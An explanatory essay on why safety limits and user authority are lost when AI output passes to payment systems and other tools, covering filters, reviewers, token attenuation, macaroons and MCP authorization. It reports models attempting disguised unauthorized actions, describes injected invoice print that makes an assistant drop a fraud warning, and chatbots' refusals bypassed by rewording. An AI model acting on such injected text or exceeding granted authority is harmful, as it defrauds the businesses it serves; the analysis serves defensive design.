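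Quarkslab then changed the tool to compare the requested number with the logged-in patient's, and restored the original, weaker instructions. The hidden comment no longer worked. Quarkslab concludes that the flaw is the missing check and that injection is a way of reaching it. The firm designed its application to fail and used an older, small model, so the demonstration doesn't measure how common the flaw is. It does show that the tool's check worked regardless of how the request reached the model.

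The label matters because a company that thinks it has an injection problem may buy a better model, which would probably help. Mellafe Zuvic reports that when attackers disguised an unauthorized action as part of the user's task, 12 cheaper models attempted it 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. But a better model would not help with the clerk's €180,000 bill, which contains no hidden text and is already read correctly by the assistant.

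### A thousandfold rise that nobody approved

The invoice company's own figures give the size of the gap. If the clerk's requests reach the bank with only the service account's limits, the most the clerk can cause in a day rises a thousandfold, from €100,000 to €100 million. Of that, a factor of 20 comes from the number of payments and a factor of 50 from their size, so carrying over just one of the clerk's limits does not close the gap:

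| Clerk's limits that the integration keeps | Most the clerk can cause in a day | Multiple of the clerk's own ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 × €250,000 = €100 million | 1,000 |
| €5,000 a payment | 400 × €5,000 = €2 million | 20 |
| 20 payments a day | 20 × €250,000 = €5 million | 50 |
| Both | 20 × €5,000 = €100,000 | 1 |

Even the last row doesn't account for the supplier list. With both limits in place, the clerk could still cause payments to the 1,960 suppliers that aren't on the clerk's list of 40.

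These figures are maximums, and an actual loss would almost certainly be smaller. The company may not have €100 million in its account, the bank may question unusual payments, and few clerks receive 400 large invoices in a day. The calculation measures how much protection the clerk's limits used to provide and no longer do.

Nobody at the company decided to remove that protection. One person set the service account's limits, another approved the integration, and a third wrote the automatic rule. Each decision was defensible, as was Tymshare's decision to let its compiler record statistics. Noticing the problem required asking what a clerk could now cause to happen, which none of their tasks called for.

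The company could widen the gap further, without changing any payment limit, by letting the assistant read the invoice mailbox directly. Anyone who can send an email could then make a request. That person has no authority to pay anything from the company's account, so the increase can't be expressed as a multiple.

A dishonest supplier could invoice for work it never did, give its correct bank account number, and add tiny print that makes the assistant leave the warning off. The print names no payee or amount, but under the automatic rule it determines whether the payment is made. In 2016, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that such indirect influence can defeat even capability tokens, which are credentials that combine the name of a target with permission to use it. These tokens stop a requester from naming a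 forbidden target, but the supplier only has to influence whether the payment system pays an account it is already allowed to pay.

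## Which safety limits survive when output leaves the AI system

The clerk's payment limits stopped having any effect once the payment system paid bills from its own service account. Safety limits can be lost in the same way when a model's output goes to another machine, because that machine has neither the model's training nor the judgment of the person who used to check the output.

An action by the external system *inherits* a safety limit if the limit can still prevent that action. Whether it can depends mostly on where people put the limit:

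| Where the limit is | Example | Does the external system's action inherit it? | Condition | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained refusal | Partly, because nobody can act on output that the model never produced | The model can recognise the harm from its input | Someone rewords the request or switches models, or the input looks harmless |
| Service around the model | Content filter, rate limit | Partly, for output that passes through that service | The integration uses the same service and settings, and recognises a blocked reply | A different route of access, a filter that is off by default, or a refusal that the integration misreads |
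| Permissions | Read-only access | Not if the external system has its own credential | The external system acts only with the restricted credential | The external system uses wider permissions |
| Users | Review by a person | Only if a person still reviews each action | The reviewer sees the output and the original material in time to refuse | An automatic rule replaces the reviewer, or the reviewer stops paying attention |
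| Terms of use | Ban on certain uses | As a duty, but not as a technical barrier | Whoever runs the external system has agreed to the terms and follows them | The output reaches somebody who never agreed to them |

### Refusals in the model

A trained refusal works by withholding output. If a model refuses to write a threatening letter, no mail program can send that letter. But the refusal doesn't change the mail program, which will still send a threatening letter written some other way.

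The model also has to recognise the harm. The invoice assistant might refuse to help someone steal from the company but still read a fraudster's invoice, because nothing in its input shows that a payment will follow.

Rewording a request can get past a refusal. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), journalists asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first. After the journalists wrote that they were in a hurry, Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI listed candidates who matched their stated politics, but Gemini did not. Software that automatically rewords and resends declined requests could get the same result without anyone intending it.

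### Filters and rate limits around the model

Providers also run filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, these block harmful output but do not directly influence the model's behavior. A company can therefore have the model without the filters.

Google's *Safety settings* lists adjustable filters for its Gemini models, covering harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to bypass safeguards. For Gemini 2.5 and later, these filters are off unless a developer turns them on, because Google considers the models' own behaviour sufficient for most uses. Other protections are always on, and Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms they cover.

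Safety limits can also differ between models from the same company. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Claude Fable 5 comes with classifiers, which are separate programs that can decline a request, but Claude Mythos 5 does not. An integration that switches from Fable to Mythos loses those classifiers.

The integration must also detect when a filter has blocked something. When a Gemini filter blocks a request, Google's application programming interface (API) returns an error. Anthropic's API instead returns a successful response in which one field marks the refusal, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains. Software that checks only for errors would miss these refusals.

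A refusal can arrive after the model has sent part of its reply, and Anthropic tells developers to discard that part. Suppose a classifier stops the invoice assistant after it has sent the supplier's name, the amount and the account number, but before it sends the warning flag. If the integration keeps those details and treats a missing flag as no warning, the payment system will pay an invoice that the assistant never finished checking.

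One weakness of rate limits is that they count requests to the model, not actions by the external system. Even if a service accepts only one request a minute, a single reply could contain 400 payment records.

### The election test and the route of access

The same model can have different safeguards depending on how people reach it. Anthropic's apps begin every conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions that includes current information and encourages behaviour such as discussing topics factually. Updates to these instructions do not apply to the API, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*.

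Whether a request gets an answer can also depend on which company hosts the model. Anthropic's API has a setting that automatically passes a declined request to another Claude model. According to the documentation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, Inspect ignores this setting and gives a warning when it reaches Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex or Microsoft's Azure.

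Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a test of seven chatbots led to a dispute about such differences. The firm Dewey Square Group ran the test for Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit that studies democracy. NPR reported that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer to one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. In one case, Claude gave Michigan voters registration deadlines later than the real ones.

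Anthropic responded that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active, because IFPG had run part of the test through the API. IFPG replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web interface answers and found them similar.

Both statements could be true. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes one of Claude's election safeguards, a banner that directs people with questions about voting procedures to TurboVote, a voting information service, but does not test how well such measures work. If the API leaves out the banner, the text of the answer stays the same, so a test that scores only the text would find no difference. A safeguard that made Claude look up current deadlines would change the text, so its absence from the API should have shown up in IFPG's comparison.

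The comparison, although internal to IFPG, is therefore evidence that missing safeguards did not cause most of the errors, but it doesn't show that both routes have the same safeguards. A voter who reads a wrong deadline beside a link to a reliable source is better off than one who reads only the deadline, and an integration that copies the answer into another program will probably omit the link.

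### Permissions, reviewers and terms of use

Read-only access restricts what an AI system can do with its own credential. A company might let an assistant read its customer database but not change it, then send the assistant's output to a second program that can. The database may now change because of what the assistant wrote. If the company gave the second program the same read-only credential, that program couldn't make the changes the company bought it to make. So the external system usually gets wider permissions of its own, and the restriction on the assistant doesn't cover what that system does with the output.

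A human reviewer can catch errors that no permission setting would, but only with the right material. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that people review outputs before using them wherever possible, and that they have what they need to check them, such as the original notes behind a summary. A clerk can compare the account numbers if the invoice is open, but not if the assistant's record is all they see. Under the automatic rule, no clerk checks the numbers at all.

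A reviewer may also be present without paying attention. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses a fatal 2016 crash in Florida in which neither a Tesla on Autopilot nor its driver braked for a truck crossing the highway. Tesla emphasised that drivers had to stay engaged and keep their hands on the wheel, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's design let them disengage for long periods and use Autopilot against Tesla's guidance. Tesla relied on the driver as a safety limit, but its design did too little to keep the driver watching the road.

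Terms of use are the weakest of these limits technically, though they can cover harms that no filter detects. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reports that Anthropic requires review by a qualified professional in high-risk advisory uses. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* reported in 2024 that Anthropic's commercial terms also made developers responsible for judging whether outputs were appropriate and when a person should review them.

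A customer who breaks the rules may lose access, according to Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*. But losing access only stops future outputs. It doesn't remove a record already in the payment queue, and it has little effect on a third company that received the output and never had an account with Anthropic.

### What integrators have to add themselves

The providers acknowledge these gaps fairly openly in their documentation. Anthropic calls safety "a shared responsibility" in *I'm planning to launch a product using the Claude API* and warns that its features are not failsafe. The safeguards it suggests to API customers include keeping an ID for each call, restricting users to a limited set of prompts, and having people review prompts that a moderation tool marks as harmful. It also offers extra filters, which developers have to enable.

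Checks can also be skipped within a single product. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that in a chain of agents, an input check runs only for the first agent and an output check only for the agent that gives the final answer. If an agent in the middle issues a refund, neither check examines it. OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the effect. It also warns that applications built on its API do not automatically inherit Auto-review, a safeguard in its coding product Codex.

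OpenAI notes that even the identifiers that help it trace misuse to one user do not carry over between APIs or sessions, so the developer has to send them again.

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a software kit for building agents, runs every tool without the user's approval unless a developer requires it. The kit also sets no limits on request rates or on the length of inputs and outputs, because Microsoft doesn't know what would be reasonable for each application. This explanation is sound, since only the invoice company knows whether €250,000 is a normal payment for a particular supplier. Providers also have a commercial reason to leave such work to their customers.

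### Safety as a property of the whole system

The integrator could add every recommended check and still build something unsafe. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for decades that safety is a property of a whole system and that people confuse it with the reliability of the system's parts. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) gives the example of someone firing a gun in an empty desert, pointed away from themselves, where the gun is both reliable and safe. If they do the same in a crowded mall, the gun is just as reliable, but firing it is unsafe.

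Leveson's method starts with *hazards*, states of the system that can lead to a loss people find unacceptable. At the invoice company, one hazard is a payment order to an account that doesn't belong to the supplier. The company has to trace how each part of the system, including the clerks and whoever writes the rules, could contribute to that hazard.

Dobbe applies this argument to AI and concludes that changes to a model alone cannot make an AI system safe. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the International AI Safety Report for defining safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs. The paper acknowledges that the definition also mentions misuse and costly malfunctions. A definition based on outputs would not cover the invoice assistant's "no warning", which is harmless until a payment rule acts on it.

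Safeguards can also interact, and studying each one separately may not show how they behave together. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a hazard analysis based on Leveson's ideas, makes this point about input filters, output monitoring and identity checks.

An AI provider could fairly object that it cannot study every system its customers build. It can still make the model better at refusing and at spotting errors, which helps many customers at once. But by Leveson's argument, a customer cannot tell from the provider's test results whether the finished system is safe.

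### Two secure servers that leak a secret together

Computer security has a mathematical version of the problem. In the late 1980s, Daryl McCullough showed that two components that each keep a secret on their own can leak it when connected. The following example is a simplified version of his.

Two mail servers, A and B, receive secret messages. To hide how many arrive, each also sends a random number of dummy messages, equally likely to be odd or even. At the end of the day, each publishes only whether its total of incoming and outgoing messages was odd or even. An outsider who sees one server's answer learns nothing about the incoming messages, because the random number makes both answers equally likely.

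Now somebody connects the servers so that each one's outgoing messages go to the other, while messages from outside reach only A. If the servers exchange 7 messages and A receives 1 from outside, B has handled 7 and A has handled 8, so B publishes "odd" and A publishes "even". If B handles *n* messages, A handles *n* + *k*, where *k* is the number from outside, so the answers differ exactly when *k* is odd. An outsider who compares the two answers learns something about the secret traffic, even though both servers still follow their own rules. The random numbers no longer hide anything because they affect both totals equally.

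McCullough also defined a stronger security property that does hold after components are connected, so integrators should check whether the particular property they rely on carries over. Safety limits on AI models can fail in a similar way when the models are used together, since a person can split a harmful task among several models that each receive only a harmless part.

### Ariane 5

Unchanged software can fail when it is reused, because the people who wrote it made assumptions about where it would run. On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. Its inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement, was almost the same as the one on the older Ariane 4.

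Part of the unit's software aligned it before launch and kept running for a while after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this let an interrupted countdown restart quickly. Ariane 5 didn't need the feature, but its engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

The alignment software converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause errors in such conversions. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to save computing capacity, reasoning that physical limits or a wide margin would keep those three in range. Ariane 5 had a different trajectory and built up horizontal speed much faster, so one of the unprotected values went out of range and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and shut down too.

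The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) found that the project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's specification. The supplier tested the unit rigorously, but never with the new trajectory. Simulations of the whole rocket used software stand-ins instead of the real units. According to the Board, a ground test with simulated signals from the planned flight would have exposed the failure. The Board also thought that suppliers of critical devices should have to declare the devices' limits.

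### A warning that the payment system never reads

The invoice company could make the same kind of mistake with its warning flag. In the example so far, the automatic rule reads the flag. Suppose instead that the payment system is older than the assistant and holds a payment only when a clerk has ticked its own "hold" box. The payment system's import format has no field for an outside warning, so the person who built the integration put the warning in a notes field. This worked while clerks approved the payments, because they could see the notes on their screens.

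The company then introduces a rule that the payment system pays every record with an empty hold box. A fraudster sends a copy of the printing firm's €1,800 bill with a different bank account. The integration gives the assistant the bill and the firm's usual account number. The assistant detects the difference and returns a warning. The integration copies the warning into the notes but leaves the hold box empty, so the payment system pays the fraudster.

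Testing the parts separately would not reveal the mistake, because the assistant flags the false account, the integration transfers every detail, and the payment system holds any record whose box somebody has ticked. A more accurate assistant would not help either. The share of frauds the company blocks equals the share the assistant flags times the share of those flags that stop a payment. If ten such invoices arrive in a year, the assistant flags nine, and the clerks stop eight of those, the company blocks 80%. Once nobody reads the notes, the company blocks none, even if the assistant flags all ten.

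*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) argues that when AI advice goes wrong, people tend to blame the developers' design or the user's error and overlook whoever integrated the system. The paper is about military decisions, but the point also applies to the notes field, because the person who built the integration may be the only one who knew where the warning went.

The company could easily find the mistake by sending an invoice with a false account through the whole chain and checking whether the payment stops. A simple fix is for the integration to tick the hold box whenever there is a warning or the flag is missing. This fix still depends on the assistant detecting the false account, so the company also needs protection that doesn't rely on the AI system.

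### Inherited limits that are too strict or wrong

Holding every flagged payment can also overload the clerks who check them. Suppose the company buys a competitor and takes over its 300 suppliers. The company has no usual account on record for any of them, so the assistant flags all 300 first invoices. If a clerk needs ten minutes to phone each supplier, the checks take 50 hours. Clerks under that pressure may start clearing warnings without phoning anyone, and the limit would then fail to stop a fraudulent invoice.

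A limit can also do harm when it works as specified. The Ariane unit's specification required it to shut down after any software exception. The engineers had assumed that errors would come from random hardware faults, where it makes sense to switch from the faulty unit to the backup. But this error came from software that both units shared, so the rule shut down two healthy units in flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board noted that the units could have continued to supply their best estimates.

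AI providers' filters have a similar problem when a specialist uses a general service. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers can block harmless cybersecurity work and beneficial research in the life sciences. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a special access program for life scientists who need a less restricted service. A researcher refused in a chat window can rephrase the question or ask a colleague, but a laboratory program that requests a summary from the model may stop or continue without one.

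Anthropic's remedy of passing the request to another model keeps the program running, but earlier testing may not cover the model that answers. A company that tested one model on 5,000 invoices may get some of its records from a different one, and later requests in the same conversation may keep going to that model for about an hour. The integration can check which model answered because the response includes the model's name. Developers can also restrict the fallback to models they have tested.

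Developers can also loosen a limit for a particular use. Google gives the example of a developer writing video game dialogue, who may reasonably allow more content that Google's filter rates as dangerous. The filter rates how likely content is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be, so a looser setting can also let through something rare and serious. That setting may suit the game, but it carries over if the studio later copies the code into a customer service assistant.

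## Credentials that can only narrow authority as it is passed on

The invoice assistant's record doesn't include the clerk's payment limits, so they have no effect in the payment system. The company can fix this by putting the limits into a credential sent with the record and making the payment system refuse any payment the credential doesn't cover. The clerk's limits then apply in the payment system, even though its service account could pay far more.

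This only works if the programs that handle the credential along the way can't loosen it. Security engineers call this property *attenuation*, which means that a holder can narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it.

### The subset rule

Gallo states attenuation as a rule about sets. Let C₀ be the set of actions that a person authorizes at the start of a task, C₁ the set that the first program may carry out as part of the task, C₂ the set for the second program, and so on. Each set has to lie inside the one before it:

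C₍ᵢ₊₁₎ ⊆ Cᵢ

The proof that no program can exceed the original authority takes two lines:

1. Applying the rule at every step gives Cₙ ⊆ Cₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ C₀.
2. Every action in Cₙ is therefore also in C₀, so no program can use authority that was missing at the start.

C₀ is usually much smaller than the person's full authority. When the clerk approves one bill, C₀ contains only that payment, even though the clerk is authorized to pay 40 suppliers. C₀ must also fall within the clerk's own authority, so the clerk cannot start a valid chain for the €180,000 bill.

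If one program drops some of the authority it was given, no later program in the chain can restore it. Suppose the clerk's approval covers both making and cancelling a payment, but the integration passes on only the permission to make it. If someone then finds a mistake, the payment system can't cancel the payment under that approval, and the clerk has to give a new one.

The proof assumes that nobody can forge a link in the chain. It also covers only authority passed down the chain, but the payment system has its own service account. If the payment system falls back on that account when a credential is missing or too narrow, the proof is still correct but doesn't apply to the payment.

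The rule doesn't limit quantities either. Suppose a coordinating agent passes the clerk's authority for the day to three sub-agents. Each sub-agent's set lies inside C₀, but if each keeps its own count, together they can make 60 payments instead of 20. A daily limit therefore needs one counter that all the sub-agents share, and the payment system is the natural place for it. Gallo's model covers only a single line of steps and leaves branching to future work.

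### When two systems describe actions differently

Comparing two sets of actions requires a common vocabulary, which connected systems often lack. The company's accounting software might have a permission called "approve invoice", while the payment system has "create payment" and "release payment", and the bank has only "transfer". Somebody has to write a translation, T, from each vocabulary to the next. The rule then becomes:

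C₍ᵢ₊₁₎ ⊆ T(Cᵢ)

A translation that is too broad widens authority without breaking this rule. If T turns "approve this invoice" into "release any payment to this supplier", the payment system can pay invoices the clerk never saw and still stay inside T(Cᵢ). Gallo treats this as an error in the company's policy and leaves checking translations to future work. Translation also weakens the proof, which now guarantees only that the last program stays within what the successive translations allow, and only if translating a smaller set never produces a larger result.

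A small mistake in translation can remove a limit altogether. Suppose the accounting software sends a limit of €3,200 as 320,000 cents, and the payment system reads the number as euros. The new limit of €320,000 is higher than the largest payment the service account can make, so it has no effect.

### Token exchange

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes an OAuth extension for passing authority between programs. A program can exchange a token it has received for a new one that suits the next system. At the invoice company, the integration would send the clerk's token and a token identifying itself to the authorization server, which issues tokens, and name the payment system as the one it needs to call. The server would check both tokens and issue a new one. In the standard's worked example, the new token lasts one minute.

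The new token can express impersonation, in which case it identifies only the clerk and the payment system can't distinguish the integration from the clerk. It can instead express delegation by identifying the clerk as the subject and the integration as the actor, in an "act" field. The payment system could then record that the integration acted for the clerk, whereas the bank's records show only the service account. The clerk's original token can also include a "may_act" field that lists who may act for the clerk, which helps the authorization server reject other programs.

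In token exchange, the new token may have a smaller scope than the old one, but the standard doesn't require it. Whoever runs the authorization server decides, so a company that wants the subset rule has to configure it.

The standard also restricts how a recipient can use the history of a longer chain. Each "act" field can contain an earlier one, so a token can list every program that handled the request. But Jones and colleagues specify that earlier actors are listed only for information and that recipients must not consider them in access decisions. Suppose the company wants to block payments whose requests passed through an agent that reads the open web. If that agent is two steps back, the token can list it, but the payment system is not allowed to refuse the payment for that reason.

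Two drafts from 2026 propose additions. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that there are no common rules for preserving and checking the path across several exchanges, and defines six ways to do it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards also lack a consistent way to classify actors so that a recipient can tell an AI agent from other kinds of actor.

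### Naming the recipient and the action

A stolen token is more useful to a thief if it works at several systems. An OAuth extension called Resource Indicators (RFC 8707) addresses this with *audience restriction*. The client states which server it will use the token with, the authorization server ties the token to that server, and other servers reject it. A thief who copied an integration's payment token could not use it on the personnel database, but could still do anything the token allows on the payment system, because audience restriction limits only where a token works.

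Limiting the action requires more detail than an ordinary OAuth scope provides, since a scope is a short label such as "read profile" or "make payments". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, defines a field that can describe a single action. Their example is a payment of €123.50, specified with the merchant's name, the account number and a reference. The authorization server can show these details to the user before asking for consent, and the payment system can then enforce them.

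The authorization server must reject a request that contains an unknown field or lacks a required one. This rule would have prevented the company's mistake with the notes field, because the server would have returned an error for a restriction it didn't understand instead of dropping it.

Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests and tell which is narrower, because each service defines its own fields. In one service, permission to write may include permission to read, while another may treat the two as separate. A missing amount might mean "no payment" or "no limit". Whoever designs a payment service therefore has to write its subset check by hand, and permissions still need translating between services that use the same standard. The IETF draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026) would have authorization servers publish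 machine-readable descriptions of the fields they accept. These would help a client write a valid request, but they wouldn't show which of two valid requests is wider.

### Macaroons

With token exchange, a program has to contact the authorization server at every step. *Macaroons*, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let a holder narrow a credential without contacting anyone. A macaroon has an identifier, a list of restrictions called *caveats*, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a standard function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the key or work out the key from it.

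The payment system keeps a secret root key, K, and computes the first signature from the identifier:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

Each caveat then produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

The macaroon contains only the latest signature. Suppose the payment system gives the clerk's software a macaroon with the caveat "at most €5,000" and the signature s₁. The software adds the caveat "only the printing firm", computes s₂ from s₁, replaces s₁ with s₂, and sends the macaroon to the integration. The integration can add a third caveat by computing s₃ from s₂.

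The integration would need s₁ to remove the caveat about the printing firm, but it never received s₁ and can't calculate it from s₂. If it deletes only the caveat's text, the payment system will recompute the chain from K, get a signature that doesn't match, and refuse the payment.

Adding a looser caveat doesn't widen a macaroon's authority, because the payment system requires every caveat to hold. A macaroon that contains both "at most €5,000" and "at most €250,000" still allows only €5,000.

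Macaroons also have limits. Narrowing a macaroon restricts only those who receive the narrower version, so the clerk's software still has s₁ and can use it. Whoever checks a macaroon needs the root key, and could use that key to create macaroons without any caveats. This is fine when the payment system checks credentials it issued, but a company would probably not want to share its root key with a bank. Gallo adds that a macaroon is a *bearer credential*, one that works for anybody who holds it. Unless a caveat ties it to a particular request, a program can use it for other requests.

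### A token for one invoice

Suppose the printing firm sends another bill, for €3,200, and the clerk approves it. The company could combine these mechanisms in a token that covers only this payment:

| Part of the token | Value | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The clerk | Token exchange |
| Actor | The invoice integration | Token exchange |
| Where it works | The payment system | Audience restriction |
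| Supplier | The printing firm, at its usual bank account | Rich authorization request |
| Invoice | This invoice's number | Rich authorization request |
| Amount | €3,200 | Rich authorization request |
| Lifetime | Ten minutes | Expiry time |
| Number of uses | One | Token ID, which the payment system stores after use |

A thief who stole this token could only make the company pay its own bill. Someone using the service account could send out up to €100 million in a day, 31,250 times the amount of that bill.

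The account number should not come from the assistant's record. If it does, a fraudster who puts a different account on the invoice gets that account into the token, and the false payment looks properly authorized. With rich authorization requests, an authorization server can add details to a request before it issues the token. The company could therefore define its payment requests so that the server always takes the account number from the company's supplier records.

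The payment system has to enforce single use, since a copy of a token is identical to the original. After the first payment, it adds the token's ID to a list and rejects any later request with the same ID. The ten-minute lifetime keeps this list short, because the payment system can delete an ID once the token has expired.

The short lifetime is a problem for the automatic rule, which pays each bill on its due date. If the clerk approves the bill three weeks early, a token issued then would expire long before the payment. The company could instead store the clerk's approval and have the authorization server exchange it for a ten-minute token on the due date. The approval would last three weeks but cover only one payment of €3,200 to the printing firm.

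### What MCP requires

The July 28, 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol contains some of these mechanisms, but authorization is still optional. Implementations that offer it over HTTP should follow the specification's rules. Servers that run on the user's own computer and exchange messages directly with the client should instead take credentials from their environment, which is close to ambient authority.

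For implementations that follow the rules, the main requirements are:

- The client must name the server it wants to reach in every request for a token, even if the authorization server doesn't support audience restriction.
- The client must send a token with every HTTP request, and never in the web address.
- The server must check that each token was meant for it and reject all others.
- The server must not pass on a token it has received.

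The rule about naming the server already appears in the June 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists a new defence against *mix-up attacks*, in which somebody who controls one authorization server tricks a client into sending it a login code that came from an honest server. The client must now record which server it expects an answer from and compare this with the issuer's name in the answer, if there is one. Authorization servers should include that name but don't have to, so the check does nothing when an honest server leaves it out. Clients must also keep the credentials from each authorization server separate.

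*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) counts six changes to authorization. Tabata finds no fundamentally new concept among them and sees their value in making explicit which server vouches for what. This also lets companies use the login and permission systems they already have.

### Why MCP forbids passing a token on

Suppose the invoice company runs a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server between the integration and the bank. The simplest design would forward the integration's token to the bank unchanged. MCP's *Security Best Practices* calls this "token passthrough" and gives several reasons against it.

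If the same token works at both the MCP server and the bank, the integration could call the bank directly and bypass any rate limits or checks in the MCP server. The bank might also trust the token, assuming that the MCP server had checked it. The bank's logs might not show that the request came through the MCP server, which would make an investigation harder. An attacker who broke into one service could use the tokens found there at every other service that accepts them.

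An MCP server that calls another service therefore needs a separate token from that service's own authorization server, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*. The bank would then know it is dealing with the MCP server, and the MCP server would have to check the integration's token itself.

### What MCP leaves out

The ban keeps the two tokens separate, but no rule in the specification relates the permissions of one to those of the other. The MCP server could accept a token for one €3,200 invoice and then call the bank with a token that covers every supplier. It would follow the rules on audience and forwarding but could still be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. To enforce the subset rule, the company has to program the MCP server to request no more authority from the bank than the integration's token allows.

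Permissions can also grow during a task. When a server rejects a request because the token's scope is too small, the client should ask for a new token that covers the permissions it requested before plus the missing ones. Otherwise, it would have to ask for the old permissions again when it needed them. An assistant that reads invoices, then creates a payment and later cancels it may end up with a token for all three actions. The authorization server still has to grant each increase, and the user may have to consent, but the token may eventually be much wider than the current step needs.

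The initial grant of authority can also be broad. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a client needs, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. Model Context Protocol advises servers to keep that list short and warns that users abandon consent screens that ask for too much. It also recommends short token lifetimes but doesn't require them.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, trace these gaps to OAuth. A token's contents are fixed once the server issues it, but an agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs something else. OAuth's designers also did not plan for agents that delegate to other agents. If a coding agent asks a ticketing agent to do something for a developer, the two would need several nested tokens. According to Ibrahim and Li, MCP's use of OAuth 2.1 protects tokens better but does not change what delegation and scope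 mean.

### The gap analysis of August 2026

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined how four widely used frameworks handle delegation between agents in *Delegation Without Trust*. They assumed that an attacker fully controls the model's output and asked whether the rest of the system would still contain the damage. They considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions through prompt injection, and a compromised sub-agent.

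Their method differed between frameworks, so the results don't all have the same weight:

| Framework | Method | Protection by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Ran the software with a scripted agent in place of a model | None |
| CrewAI | Inspected the code that runs tools | None |
| AutoGen | Inspected the code that runs tools | None |
| MCP | Read the July 2026 authorization rules | Partial, against stolen tokens only |

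MCP gets partial credit because audience restriction stops a thief from using a token at a different server. The LangGraph finding is the best supported because Dantuluri and Sundi observed the forbidden tool calls going through, and it agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's separate audit of LangChain and LangGraph. None of the three software frameworks is presented as an authorization system, so the result shows what developers have to add rather than a defect in the code.

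Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools and checks every call. Its tokens resemble macaroons, with caveats that a holder can add but not remove, and each token is tied to one agent's identity. They generated 2,000 random delegation scenarios in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. When the main agent handed its own token to a sub-agent, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions in every scenario. With the broker, it could reach 1.5 on average.

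Both numbers follow largely from the design of the test. The token in the first arrangement permitted everything, so the sub-agent could reach everything, and 1.5 is the average size of the tasks the researchers generated. An environment with a million actions would have produced a much larger ratio. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this and emphasize instead that a compromised sub-agent's reach under the broker depends on its task, not on the size of the environment. This follows from the subset rule, so the experiment mainly confirms that their code follows the rule.

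The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. As the researchers expected, one further attack worked, in which an attacker who could present the victim's identity used the victim's stolen token. Binding a token to an agent is therefore only as secure as the system that identifies agents. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a language model needs to answer.

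Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They haven't released the broker's code, and they haven't yet connected the broker to any of the four frameworks or tested it with a live model. The study therefore supports the claim that narrowing tokens is technically feasible and adds little overhead, but it doesn't show how much damage narrowing would prevent in a real company.

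Whether companies apply even the existing rules is a separate problem. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study in which Zhou and colleagues examined 7,973 live remote MCP servers and found that more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

### Misuse within the granted scope

The main objection to relying on attenuation is that much harm can be done without excess authority. If the printing firm bills €3,200 for work it never did and the clerk approves the bill, the token is valid and names the right supplier, account and amount, but the company still loses the money. A compromised agent can likewise misuse the authority it was given for its own task.

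Several permitted actions can also add up to something the company would have refused. Suppose the printing firm wants €98,000 for work it never did. A single bill would exceed the clerk's limit, so the firm sends 20 bills of €4,900. The clerk can approve all of them in one day without breaking any limit, and the authorization server will issue 20 valid tokens.

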